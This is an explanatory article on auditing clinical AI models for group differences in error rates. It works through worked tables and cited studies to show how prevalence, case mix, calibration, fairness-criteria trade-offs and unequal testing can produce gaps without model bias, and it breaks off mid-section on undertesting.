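# Separating model bias from prevalence, practice and guideline effects in clinical AI error rates

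## What a gap in error rates measures

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) systems use a patient's hospital records, such as vital signs, an X-ray or a doctor's note, to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will soon develop one. They include risk scores with a handful of inputs, neural networks that read images, and language models that work from text. An audit counts a system's mistakes separately for different groups of patients, usually defined by sex, age, race or ethnicity. The crude gap is the unadjusted difference in an error rate between two groups. It is easier to compute than to interpret, because the number of mistakes depends on who the patients are and how the hospital tests and treats them, as well as on the model.

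The P-WIN model runs live in a paediatric intensive care unit and warns staff of critical deterioration up to a day ahead. *P-WIN deployment* reports that it caught 83% of deteriorations in White patients and 57% in Black patients. The difference was not statistically significant (P = .07), and the developers describe the model as fair, but the sample is too small to support that conclusion. The 95% confidence interval for Black patients runs from 33% to 81%, which implies roughly fifteen events, so one more miss would lower the figure by six or seven points. By the same rough calculation, the gap between the groups could be anywhere from zero to about fifty points, so the model could be fair or very unfair.

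Chance is therefore one explanation for a gap, even in larger audits. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* covered 45,602 women but had fewer than 300 positive cases in 25 of its 29 subgroups.

If the P-WIN gap is real, the model may be at fault, for instance because it was trained on data from too few Black children. But a sound model could produce the same numbers. Deterioration may have been rarer among the Black children in the unit (a difference in prevalence), or they may have had illnesses that give less warning (a difference in case mix, the spread of severity, age, other illnesses and risk within a group). Nurses may have measured their vital signs less often, giving the model less data. The unit's own protocol may have brought early treatment to some children, preventing their predictable crises and leaving only the sudden ones to be counted.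 Or a published guideline may call for testing or treating one group differently, in which case the records differ by design. These explanations are all guesses about P-WIN, and the two groups' sensitivities alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

### The table behind the rates

Most of the error rates in an audit come from one small table. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* tested a pneumonia detector on 250 cases and 250 non-cases of each sex.

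| | Men with pneumonia | Men without | Women with pneumonia | Women without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 205 | 55 | 200 | 73 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 195 | 50 | 177 |
| Total | 250 | 250 | 250 | 250 |

Sensitivity (the true positive rate) is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags: 205/250, or 82%, for men and 200/250, or 80%, for women. The false positive rate is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags: 55/250, or 22%, for men and 73/250, or 29%, for women. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate. Sensitivity and the false positive rate are each calculated within a column of the table. Positive predictive value is calculated along the top row, as the share of flagged people who have the condition: 205/260, or 79%, for men and 200/273, or 73%, for women. Sensitivity matters to a patient with pneumonia, while a doctor looking at a flag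 needs the positive predictive value, which would be lower in a clinic where fewer than half the patients have pneumonia.

This detector finds pneumonia about equally well in both sexes but gives women more false alarms. The confidence interval for the sensitivity gap includes zero, while the interval for the gap in false alarm rates runs from about 0.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the observed rates, so that about 10% of people given a 10% risk have the condition. The table shows only the observed rates, because the threshold (the score at or above which the model flags a patient) has turned each predicted probability into a yes or a no. Among flagged patients, 79% of men and 73% of women had the condition. If the detector had given both groups an average probability of 79%, that average would be right for the men and six percentage points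 too high for the women. A proper check repeats this comparison across the whole range of predicted risk.

Moving the threshold changes every count in the table except the totals. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) argue that the threshold should be based on the consequences of the decision. In their example, a model estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, and a 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a real cancer.

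### Equal error rates and equal calibration

Write $Y=1$ for a patient who has the condition, $\hat{Y}=1$ for one whom the model flags, $R$ for the predicted risk and $A$ for the patient's group. Equal error rates, which the fairness literature calls separation or equalized odds, means that among people with the same true state the group makes no difference to the chance of a flag:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b), \quad y = 0, 1$$

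Equalized odds requires groups to have equal sensitivity ($y=1$) and equal false positive rates ($y=0$). Many audits test only the $y=1$ condition, called equal opportunity. *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data* does so on the grounds that a missed diagnosis is worse than a false alarm. The pneumonia detector comes close to equal opportunity but fails equalized odds.

Equal calibration, or sufficiency, swaps the two sides. Among people with the same predicted risk, the group should make no difference to the chance of having the condition:

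$$P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=a) = P(Y=1 \mid R=r, A=b)$$

Calibration within each group also requires both sides to equal $r$. Once a threshold turns the risk into a flag, the nearest equivalent is equal positive predictive value across groups, or predictive parity.

A model can be well calibrated across groups and still have different error rates in each. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) used emergency visits to a Boston hospital to predict which patients the doctors would admit. Calibration was generally good across racial groups, but sensitivity was 65% in White patients and 54% in Black patients, and false positive rates were 17% and 11%. The hospital had admitted 43.5% of the White patients in the test data and 28.4% of the Black patients. When the outcome is that much more common in one group, an imperfect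 model generally cannot have both good calibration and equal error rates.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, ignores the true state and requires only that the model flag the same share of each group. A perfectly accurate model fails it whenever prevalence differs between groups. *Easy ensemble classifier-group and intersectional fairness and threshold (EEC-GIFT)*, which studies eligibility for lung cancer screening, therefore explicitly assumes that Black and White smokers develop the disease at similar rates. For equal opportunity, it also assumes that data collection was unbiased. This second assumption matters far beyond that paper, because $Y$ in every formula above is meant to be the patient's true state, but an auditor has only the label, which is the answer somebody recorded.

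Many other criteria exist. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) searched the literature from 2014 to 2024 and found 63 fairness metrics in 42 papers. Researchers had defined only 19 of the metrics explicitly for health care, and just one measured clinical utility, meaning whether decisions made with the model do more good than harm. The preprint, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), reported 62 metrics from 41 papers, including 18 metrics for health care and the same single utility metric. Neither version counts how many metrics anyone has validated clinically. The published abstract refers only to "inadequate clinical validation", so it would be a mistake to quote 19 as the number shown to work in health care.

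Matos and colleagues rate equalized odds "inadvisable" despite its wide use, because it is unclear how to combine two error rates into one verdict. They would rather see the rates side by side. Among the few metrics they recommend, each with conditions, is equality of AUROC (the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it), provided that a calibration measure goes with it. Another is the utility metric, subgroup net benefit. For each group it is

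sensitivity × prevalence − false positive rate × (1 − prevalence) × *w*,

where *w* is the odds at the threshold. If the pneumonia detector's threshold stood for a 20% risk, *w* would be 0.25 and the net benefit 0.38 for men and 0.36 for women, a small difference, since at that threshold a false alarm costs only a quarter of what a found case is worth. The metric was still a preprint when the review assessed it; the journal *Epidemiology* has since published it, as THIS Institute's *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2025) records.

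In practice, papers have often reported no fairness metric at all. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers on models for heart disease and COVID-19 and found no fairness metric in any of them.

### Confounding when nobody assigned the group

Groups of patients differ in age, in illness and in how they enter the data. A causal diagram, in which an arrow means that one thing affects another, helps separate these differences. The diagram below simplifies an example from Matos and colleagues about a model that helps decide which men need a prostate biopsy. Men whose blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA) reaches about 3 ng/mL may have a biopsy, and the biopsy result is the label.

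```
age - - - - group ----> access to care ----> biopsy
 |                                             ^
 +----> high-grade cancer ----> PSA level -----+
```

The dashed line means only that one group happens to be older. In a study of a treatment, a confounder is a variable that affects both who gets the treatment and how they fare. For example, surgeons may operate more readily on younger men, who would live longer anyway. In an audit, the term is used more loosely for a variable that differs in distribution between the groups and also affects the error rate. Age would be a confounder in this sense if the model raised more false alarms in older men, whose PSA often rises without cancer.

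Access to care is a mediator, a variable through which group membership affects an outcome. Adjusting for it removes the part of the gap that arises through access. Whether an auditor wants that depends on whether it is fair for group membership to affect the outcome in this way.

Biopsy is a collider because the arrows from access and PSA meet there. Looking only at men who had a biopsy creates an association between the two. A man with poor access probably needed a very high PSA to get a biopsy, so among biopsied men poor access and high PSA go together even if they are unrelated in the population. This is a form of selection bias, the distortion that arises because some patients are more likely than others to enter the data.

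The effect on an error rate can be large. Suppose two groups each have 100 cancers, 60 obvious and 40 subtle, and a model flags every obvious cancer and misses every subtle one. In the group with good access to care, biopsies find all 100 cancers, so measured sensitivity is 60%. In the group with worse access, biopsies find 55 of the obvious cancers and 10 of the subtle ones, so measured sensitivity is 55 out of 65, or 85%. The model performs identically in both groups, but the audit makes it look much better in the group with worse access.

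A performance gap can unexpectedly favor a minority group. *Paradoxical inflation of prediction model performance measures in minority patient subgroups* reports a model that did better on most measures in Black patients than in White patients. The advantage shrank when the Black patients were compared with White patients matched to them on recorded characteristics. The difference that remains between groups that are alike on chosen variables is called the adjusted gap.

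I think the literature's causal vocabulary makes it tempting to call the adjusted gap the effect of race on the error rate.

Nobody assigns patients a race the way a trial assigns a drug, and it is hard to say what the same patient with a different race would be. Rountree and colleagues define race as a social construct that often stands in for the social and health consequences of racism, so it combines many causes. Adjustment answers the narrower question of whether the model still makes more mistakes in one group among patients who are alike on the chosen variables.

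*Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* examined that question in a model that classifies regions of a mammogram. Race had no significant association with missed abnormalities. Architectural distortion, a pulled or puckered pattern in the breast tissue, raised the risk of a miss, even after the analysis accounted for breast density, race and age. Engineers can use this finding to decide what to improve, but the finding alone would not help patients much. If distortion were more common in one group, the model would still miss more abnormalities in that group.

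### Model bias, dataset bias and disparities in care

Model bias is a group difference caused by the model's own errors. One way to look for it is to have people read the same cases. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared a chest X-ray model with three radiologists on the same 666 images. For all three findings in the main comparison, the gaps between groups in missed disease were larger for the model. Since the patients and labels were the same, differences between the patients alone cannot explain the excess. The comparison somewhat favors the radiologists, because other radiologists supplied the labels and may share their habits.

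Dataset bias is a distortion in the data that even a perfectly fitted model would reproduce. The standard example is an American model, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less. The model therefore underestimated how ill they were, and predicting costs more accurately would not have fixed this.

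The two can be hard to separate, because the choice of model affects how much a flaw in the data distorts predictions for patients. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* examines a risk score that relies on family history, which the records understate to different degrees by race. A version without race as an input underestimated risk for Black participants. Adding race improved the calibration and raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%.

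A disparity in health or care exists whether or not anyone builds a model. The difference in Boston admission rates is one example, and the records do not show whether Black patients needed admission less often or whether doctors sent home more of those who needed it. Because the label is the doctors' decision, a model that reproduced every decision would have a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in both groups, and an audit would find no gap in its error rates even if the decisions were unfair.

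## How prevalence and case mix change error rates

A flag from the same model can mean different things in two groups of patients, because positive predictive value (PPV) depends on how common the condition is:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + \text{false positive rate} \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

In a group of 1,000 people with a prevalence of 5%, a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 40 of the 50 people with the condition and 95 of the 950 without it. Its positive predictive value is therefore 40/135, or about 30%. If the prevalence is 20%, the same model flags 160 of the 200 people with the condition and 80 of the 800 without it, and the value rises to 67%. The absence of a flag also becomes less reassuring, because about 5% of unflagged people have the condition, compared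 with about 1% at the lower prevalence.

If 10% of patients had pneumonia instead of 50%, and the pneumonia detector's error rates stayed the same, its positive predictive value would fall from 79% to 29% in men and from 73% to 23% in women.

A gap in positive predictive value is therefore weak evidence of model bias when prevalence differs between groups. Auditors often compare sensitivity and the false positive rate instead. Sensitivity is calculated only among people with the disease, and the false positive rate only among people without it, so neither depends directly on how common the disease is. However, a group with more disease usually also has a different mix of cases, which can change both rates.

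### Equal treatment with unequal error rates

In a hypothetical example, a perfectly calibrated risk score takes only three values, 2%, 10% and 40%, and the threshold is 10%. Two groups of 1,000 people differ only in how many people have each score.

| Predicted risk | A: people | A: with condition | A: without | B: people | B: with condition | B: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (not flagged) | 800 | 16 | 784 | 400 | 8 | 392 |
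| 10% (flagged) | 150 | 15 | 135 | 350 | 35 | 315 |
| 40% (flagged) | 50 | 20 | 30 | 250 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 51 | 949 | 1,000 | 143 | 857 |

Two people with the same risk get the same correct prediction and the same decision whichever group they belong to, but the model's error rates differ between the groups. Its sensitivity is 69% in group A (35 of 51 cases) and 94% in group B (135 of 143). Its false positive rate is 17% in group A (165/949) and 54% in group B (465/857). An auditor who saw only these rates might conclude that the model under-diagnoses sick people in group A and over-diagnoses healthy people in group B.

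The gap arises because 70% of the cases in group B occur among people whose predicted risk is 40%, far above the threshold, compared with 39% of the cases in group A. Almost a third of the cases in group A occur among the many people whose predicted risk is 2%.

Error rates can differ between groups even when a decision-maker applies the same standard to everyone, a problem called inframarginality. In economics, the marginal person is the one right at the threshold, and a single standard treats marginal people alike. Error rates also count people further from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is spread within each group. The legal scholar Ian Ayres discussed the problem in 2002 in work on police searches, where success rates can differ by race even if officers require the same degree of suspicion for everyone. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel applied the argument to the error rates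 of risk scores in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018).

To equalize the sensitivities by finding 94% of the cases in group A, the hospital would have to flag roughly 660 of the 800 people at 2% risk, but not people in group B with exactly the same risk. Reweighting group B to match group A's mix of risks would remove the gap without changing any decisions.

A calibrated model can still be unfair. Suppose that 100 of the 800 low-risk people in group A really have a 16% risk, which a blood test would reveal, and the other 700 have no risk. The 2% prediction is right on average for the 800, so the score passes a calibration check. A model that used the blood test would flag those 100 people and find every case in group A. The test could then remedy the original gap in sensitivity, and the developers' decision to leave it out would be partly to blame for that gap.

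### Why the fairness criteria conflict

Two results published in 2017 show that the conflict is general. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of scores that predict reoffending, relied on an identity that follows from the definitions of the error rates:

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{prevalence}}{1-\text{prevalence}} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times \text{sensitivity}$$

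The number of false alarms equals the number of correctly flagged people multiplied by the ratio of false to correct flags. Dividing by the number of people without the condition shows that the false positive rate depends on prevalence, sensitivity and positive predictive value. If two groups have the same positive predictive value and sensitivity, their false positive rates can be equal only if their prevalences are equal too. The exceptions are models that raise no false alarms and models that find no cases. For example, with a positive predictive value of 40% and a sensitivity of 80%, the false positive rate is about 6% at a prevalence of 5% and 30% at a prevalence of 20%.

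Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about the scores themselves, before anybody sets a threshold, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They asked for three properties: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups among people with the condition, and the same average score in both groups among people without it. Call those averages $y$ and $x$, and the prevalence $p$. In a calibrated group the average score of everybody equals the prevalence, so

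$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{x}{1-y}.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, then $p$ must also be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where everyone with the condition scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. In the three-level example, people with the condition have an average score of 19% in group A and 31% in group B, while people without it average 4% in group A and 12% in group B.

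These theorems explain why some gap must exist. They do not excuse every gap, since a badly miscalibrated model can have one as well.

When two groups differ only in average risk, the higher-risk group tends to have both a higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate, as group B does. The Boston admissions model that Licoppe and colleagues tested fits this pattern, with both rates higher in White patients, whom the hospital admitted more often. The pneumonia detector doesn't fit it, because it raised more false alarms in women but found a slightly smaller share of their cases. A difference in average risk alone does not explain that result.

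### Spectrum effects

Sensitivity also depends on how severe the disease is among people who have it, and specificity depends on what other conditions the people without it have. Researchers on diagnostic tests call this a spectrum effect, and David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described it in 1978. Suppose a model finds 95% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. Even if two groups have the same prevalence, the model's sensitivity will be 86% in a group where 80% of tumours are advanced and 64% in a group where 30% are.

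Healthy volunteers and patients with textbook disease are easy to tell apart, so a study that recruits them will overstate a test's accuracy. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) argues that researchers report sensitivity and specificity partly because they are easier to measure than predictive values. Researchers can estimate sensitivity from people already known to be ill, but they must assume that the estimate holds for the patients a doctor sees.

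In imaging, error rates also depend on how staff take the picture. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, trained a model to recognise cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, on chest X-rays. The model found 59% of cases when the beam passed from back to front and 46% when it passed from front to back, which magnifies the outline of the heart. Sensitivity was also lower in patients over 60 than in younger patients (45% versus 51%), as was specificity (92% versus 95%). Because both rates were worse in the older patients, higher risk alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

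### Which rates carry over to another population

In the opening calculation, sensitivity and specificity were fixed, so the predictive value changed, whereas in the three-level example, the risk at each score was fixed and sensitivity changed. Each example depends on an assumption about why the condition is more common in one group.

Sadatsafavi, Pereira and Chen (2025), in *Transportability of Prognostic Markers*, make these assumptions explicit with a deliberately simple model of disease. A marker $T$, such as a mutation in the gene BRCA1, can lead to breast cancer. So can a set of alternative causes $V$, such as smoking. Neither is enough without further causes $U$ that every case requires, such as whatever turns a pre-cancer malignant. A person gets the disease if

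$$(T \text{ or } V) \text{ and } U.$$

Among people with the marker, the share who get the disease equals the share who have $U$. Among people without it, the share who get the disease is $P(U) \times P(V)$ if the causes are independent. Both predictive values therefore stay the same when populations differ only in how many people carry the marker. The same happens in the three-level example, where the groups differ only in how many people are at each risk. For breast cancer, this assumption would mean that rates vary between populations only because the frequency of BRCA1 mutations varies, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues consider unrealistic.

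Sensitivity and specificity would both stay constant only through an even more unusual coincidence. For sensitivity to stay the same, the prevalence of the alternative causes would have to rise in exact proportion to the odds of having the marker. Sensitivity and specificity did not both hold steady in any of the scenarios that Sadatsafavi and colleagues simulated.

Yet hospitals often assume that they do. When analysts adapt a logistic regression model to a new hospital by changing its intercept to match local prevalence, they are applying Bayes' rule:

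$$\text{log odds of disease given the marker} = \text{log odds of prevalence} + \text{log likelihood ratio}$$

The likelihood ratio compares how often a marker value occurs in people with and without the disease, so it stays constant only if sensitivity and specificity do. In a numerical example that shows the size of the errors, the marker comes from a population with 47% prevalence, and the new population has 62% prevalence because all three kinds of cause are more common there.

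| In the new population | Positive predictive value | Negative predictive value | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 80% | 47% | 43% | 82% |
| If predictive values carry over | 75% | 63% | 50% | 83% |
| If sensitivity and specificity carry over | 85% | 47% | 40% | 88% |
| If the odds of every cause rise equally | 83% | 49% | 47% | 84% |

Negative predictive value is the share of people without a flag, or here without the marker, who are free of the disease. Carrying over the old predictive values makes people without the marker look much safer than they are. Correcting for prevalence nearly eliminates that error but overstates the risk of people with the marker. The third method, which Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose for cases where only the new prevalence is known, also gets some results wrong. The numbers are invented, so they don't show which method works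 best for real tests.

The direction of causation is a rough guide to which quantity stays constant between groups. Age and smoking help cause heart attacks, so the risk at a given age and smoking history may be similar in two groups. Pneumonia causes the shadow on an X-ray, so the share of pneumonias that cast a visible shadow may be the more stable quantity, provided that severity is similar. Many clinical models use both causes and effects of disease as inputs. An auditor who attributes a gap in error rates to prevalence alone should therefore be able to name the quantity assumed to stay constant, and check it.

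### Ranking within a group and across groups

AUROC, or AUC, measures ranking and needs no threshold, but it still depends on how widely risks are spread, because people with nearly the same risk are hard to rank. In the three-level example, the AUROC is 0.78 in group A and 0.81 in group B, counting ties as half. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) examined 469 models and found a larger difference, with a model's AUROC typically varying by about 0.05 between settings.

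The AUROC for the two groups combined is 0.83, higher than in either group alone, because it also includes pairs of people from different groups. A person from group B with the condition outranks a person from group A without it 93% of the time, which raises the average. A person from group A with the condition outranks a person from group B without it only 62% of the time, but there are far fewer of these pairs.

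A metric is collapsible if its overall value is a weighted average of its values in the groups. AUROC is not collapsible because it is defined on pairs of patients, so no single patient has a value that could enter an average (*Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining*, 2025). Sensitivity is collapsible, with each group weighted by its number of cases. In the example, overall sensitivity is 88%, close to group B's 94%, because group B has 143 of the 194 cases. A simple average of the two groups would be 82%.

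The term "non-collapsibility" comes from research on treatment effects, where odds ratios behave similarly. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) gives an example in which a drug has an odds ratio of 0.166 in men and 0.167 in women, but 0.26 in everyone together. In an audit, non-collapsibility means that a model can have a good overall AUROC without having an equally good one in any group, and that a difference between a group's AUROC and the overall figure does not necessarily indicate a shortfall in that group.

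*A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should look at pairs of patients from different groups, because doctors usually apply the same treatment threshold to everybody. A model could rank Black patients correctly among themselves and still place all of them too low compared with White patients. Earlier researchers proposed a cross-group AUROC for each pairing of groups, but with ten groups this gives a hundred numbers. Wang and colleagues instead calculate one figure for each group, using every pair in which at least one person belongs to it.

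They tested the idea on PREVENT, a set of American equations that estimate the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. The test data covered 166,088 people, of whom 1.8% had a heart attack or another event caused by clogged arteries. They also calculated concordance, a measure similar to AUROC that accounts for when events happen. Concordance is the chance that, of two people, the one who has an event sooner was given the higher predicted risk.

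| Group | AUROC within group | Group-level AUROC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

The within-group figures for the three racial groups are almost identical, but the group-level figures differ, and the direction depends on the measure. Asian patients have the lowest group-level AUROC of the three and the highest group-level concordance. The two measures also give conflicting results for people with public insurance. Wang and colleagues describe the patterns as related but not identical, which understates the conflict. The reversal may arise partly because the AUROC counts everybody without a recorded event as healthy, however soon they left the data, whereas concordance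 drops pairs in which one person left before the other's event. Until someone explains it, the figures are a poor basis for deciding which patients PREVENT ranks badly.

The score in the three-level example is perfectly calibrated, yet its cross-group AUROCs are 93% and 62%, so the spread of risk alone can produce a large difference between them. Auditors can use cross-group ranking to decide where to look, but calibration in each group is a more direct check on whether a model places one group too low.

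### The same effects in patient records

Scotland's emergency admission score is generally well calibrated across demographic groups, but its error rates differ between them. SPARRA (Scottish Patients at Risk of Readmission and Admission) estimates the risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year for about 80% of the population, and general practitioners use it to decide who might benefit from preventive care. In *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission*, Thoma, Rogers and colleagues (2024) analysed its predictions for 4.3 million people from May 2016, counting a death within the year as an event too. They compared groups by age, sex, ethnicity, deprivation and place of residence. They attribute the unequal error rates to differences in the distribution of risk.

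Thoma and colleagues use "false negative rate" to mean the share of people below the threshold who go on to have an event. This is more commonly called the false omission rate, and it is different from one minus sensitivity. A group can have a higher false omission rate even when the model finds a larger share of its cases. If the threshold in the three-level example were 20%, the false omission rate would be 3% in group A and 6% in group B, but the model would find 39% of the cases in group A and 70% in group B. The higher false negative rate that Thoma and colleagues report in people over 65 than in people under 25 therefore doesn't show that SPARRA finds a smaller share of older people's admissions. Older people had much higher scores, which suggests that it finds a larger share.

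The gap between urban and rural residents was at most about one percentage point. It narrowed after adjustment for age, sex and deprivation, but the gap between the mainland and the islands widened, so adjustment can reveal a difference as well as remove one. The paper's summary attributes the performance differences largely to age and sex, but the gaps in false alarms barely changed after adjustment, so something else must explain them.

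Part of the difference may be that some emergencies are harder to foresee. Among people who had an event despite a score below 10%, accidents, assaults and other external causes were overrepresented in men, people under 25 and people in the most deprived areas. A score built on hospital records and prescriptions is unlikely to predict a car crash. This is a difference in case mix, and a better algorithm using the same records would probably not remove it.

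The comparison by ethnicity needs more caution. The AUROC was 0.77 overall but 0.71 in White people and 0.70 in others. Non-collapsibility could help explain why the overall figure is higher than both, but so could the 11.5% of people with no recorded ethnicity, who count only towards the overall figure and were about twenty years older on average. The ethnicity records may also contain serious errors, because 21.8% of people were recorded as nonwhite, compared with about 4% in Scotland's 2011 census.

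Thoma and colleagues conclude that the gaps do not indicate a problem with the score, and they advise against reducing accuracy to equalise error rates. The evidence for good calibration supports much of this, but it cannot rule out that the records contain less useful information about some groups, as with the missing blood test in group A.

Broad groups can also conceal large differences in risk. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023), in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, used 418,000 emergency visits by 201,000 patients to a Boston hospital. They divided four broad groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and White) into 26 narrower ones, such as Chinese, Cape Verdean and Brazilian, and tested five risk scores. Two were existing bedside scores based on vital signs. The other three were regression models that the researchers trained to predict hospitalisation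 (45% of visits), death or transfer to intensive care (6%), and return within three days (3%).

For the three trained models, the researchers checked whether any narrower group differed significantly from its broad group. Three outcomes and four broad groups gave twelve checks per metric. False positive rates differed in all twelve, but AUROC differed in only six. This is roughly what one would expect if the narrower groups differed more in their risks than in how well the models could rank their patients. Statistical power may explain some of the contrast, since rare outcomes leave many unaffected patients for estimating false positive rates.

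The study's main chart uses a different metric, the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is another name for positive predictive value. Even a model that guesses at random scores higher on this metric when the outcome is more common. Brazilian patients fared worse on it than White patients overall for all three outcomes, but this is hard to interpret without their outcome rates. Prevalence does not explain all the differences between groups, however. Movva and colleagues also found differences in calibration and in the relationship between symptoms and outcomes. Patients with the same recorded symptoms had different risks depending on their group, which case mix in the recorded variables cannot explain.

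In the cardiomegaly study, Bissoto and colleagues let an algorithm define the subgroups. They used 223,228 chest X-rays and kept 22,281 of them for testing. The algorithm sorted images into 15 clusters, using features from a general-purpose image model and the cardiomegaly model's predictions. Prevalence in the clusters ranged from 8% to 61%, accuracy from 61% to 92% and sensitivity from 10% to 98%. Among groups defined in the usual way, by recorded attributes such as sex, age and race, sensitivity ranged only from 39% to 60%.

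The study classes sensitivity as a "prevalence-independent" metric and concludes that prevalence alone cannot explain the gaps. But in the three-level example, sensitivity differs by 25 points between groups even though the model is perfectly calibrated and treats patients with equal risk the same way. Sensitivity is independent of prevalence only if the mix of cases stays the same when their number changes. Deleting cases at random would keep the mix the same, but two real groups of patients rarely have the same mix.

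Using the model's predictions to form the clusters makes the problem worse. Suppose an algorithm grouped the people in the three-level example by predicted risk. The model would flag everyone in the 40% cluster, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. It would flag no one in the 2% cluster, giving a sensitivity of zero and a specificity of 100%. These differences would arise without any fault in the model.

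The worst cluster in the study looks much like this. The model flagged nearly all of the cluster's images, giving a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 2% and an accuracy of 61%. About 61% of those patients did have an enlarged heart. If the model had given each of them a probability of about 61%, it would have been perfectly calibrated and produced almost the same results at the study's threshold of 50%. The AUROC of 0.67 doesn't prove a fault either, because grouping people with similar scores leaves only small differences to rank them by. Bissoto and colleagues attribute the cluster's errors to inflated confidence, and comparing its average predicted probability with 61% would test that directly.

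The study's conventional groups show the same pattern, but less strongly. The model found 60% of cases in Black patients and 43% in White patients, with specificities of 89% and 94% and AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.85. The published accuracies imply that roughly 21% of the Black patients' images and 14% of the White patients' showed cardiomegaly. Such differences in prevalence matter in other chest X-ray datasets too. As in groups A and B, the group with more disease has a higher sensitivity and a higher false positive rate, and the model ranks patients about equally well within each group.

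The clusters can still be useful. Two of them, both made up mostly of images with tubes and other support devices, had specificities within a few points of each other but sensitivities of 39% and 15%, and a radiologist might find out why. Another contained many patients with pacemakers. Retraining the model to do better on that cluster raised its balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on pacemaker images from 70.0% to 73.2%, though the researchers had only 200 images with pacemaker annotations for testing.

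Low sensitivity in a subgroup would be easier to interpret if the search also looked for miscalibration. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) builds separate sets of subgroups from differences in calibration, sensitivity and precision, using models that predict death in GUSTO-I, a trial of heart attack treatments. If a model were perfectly calibrated for every patient, a search based on calibration would find only noise, but a search based on sensitivity would still separate high-risk patients from low-risk ones.

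## Unequal testing and unreliable labels

Differences in prevalence and case mix can explain a gap in error rates only if the records correctly show who was ill. A patient's label depends on a series of decisions, each of which can differ between groups of patients.

The series starts when a patient notices a symptom and tries to see a doctor, which is harder for people with poor access to care. The doctor then has to suspect the right disease. Heart attacks can cause different symptoms in women than in men, so a doctor who looks for the typical male symptoms may not order a test. The test may work less well in some patients, such as small children, who often cannot blow into a lung function machine properly. Staff then turn the result into a diagnosis code, and people who rarely see a doctor have fewer codes for the same illnesses. Finally, researchers build a dataset and decide what a missing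 result means. Many do not explain this decision. *Variation in monitoring* (Teotia, Jia and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2017 review in which 49 of 107 approaches to predicting risk from electronic health records did not mention missing data.

### Counting untested patients as healthy

Many datasets treat a patient without a test result as a patient without the disease. The reasons are practical. Paying clinicians to read every chart is expensive, and a model trained only on tested patients may not work for anyone else. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, use the term disparate censorship for differences in testing rates between groups, which hide (or "censor") the true state of more patients in one group than in another. If $y$ is 1 for a patient with the disease, $t$ is 1 for a patient who had a test, and the test is always right, the recorded label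 is

$$\tilde{y} = y \times t.$$

Undertesting means that doctors test one group less than another at the same level of risk. It doesn't always occur with disparate censorship, which is a difference in overall testing rates between groups. A healthier group may need fewer tests, and equal testing rates can hide undertesting if one group is sicker.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 with a disease, and doctors test 80% of group A and 50% of group B. In each group, a model flags 160 of the 200 sick people and 40 of the 800 healthy ones. Its true sensitivity is 80%, its false positive rate 5% and its positive predictive value 80%. An auditor working from the records can get quite different rates, depending on whom the doctors test and what the auditor does with untested patients.

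| | Prevalence (A / B) | Sensitivity (A / B) | False positive rate (A / B) | Positive predictive value (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 20% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 5% / 5% | 80% / 80% |
| Random testing, untested count as healthy | 16% / 10% | 80% / 80% | 9% / 13% | 64% / 40% |
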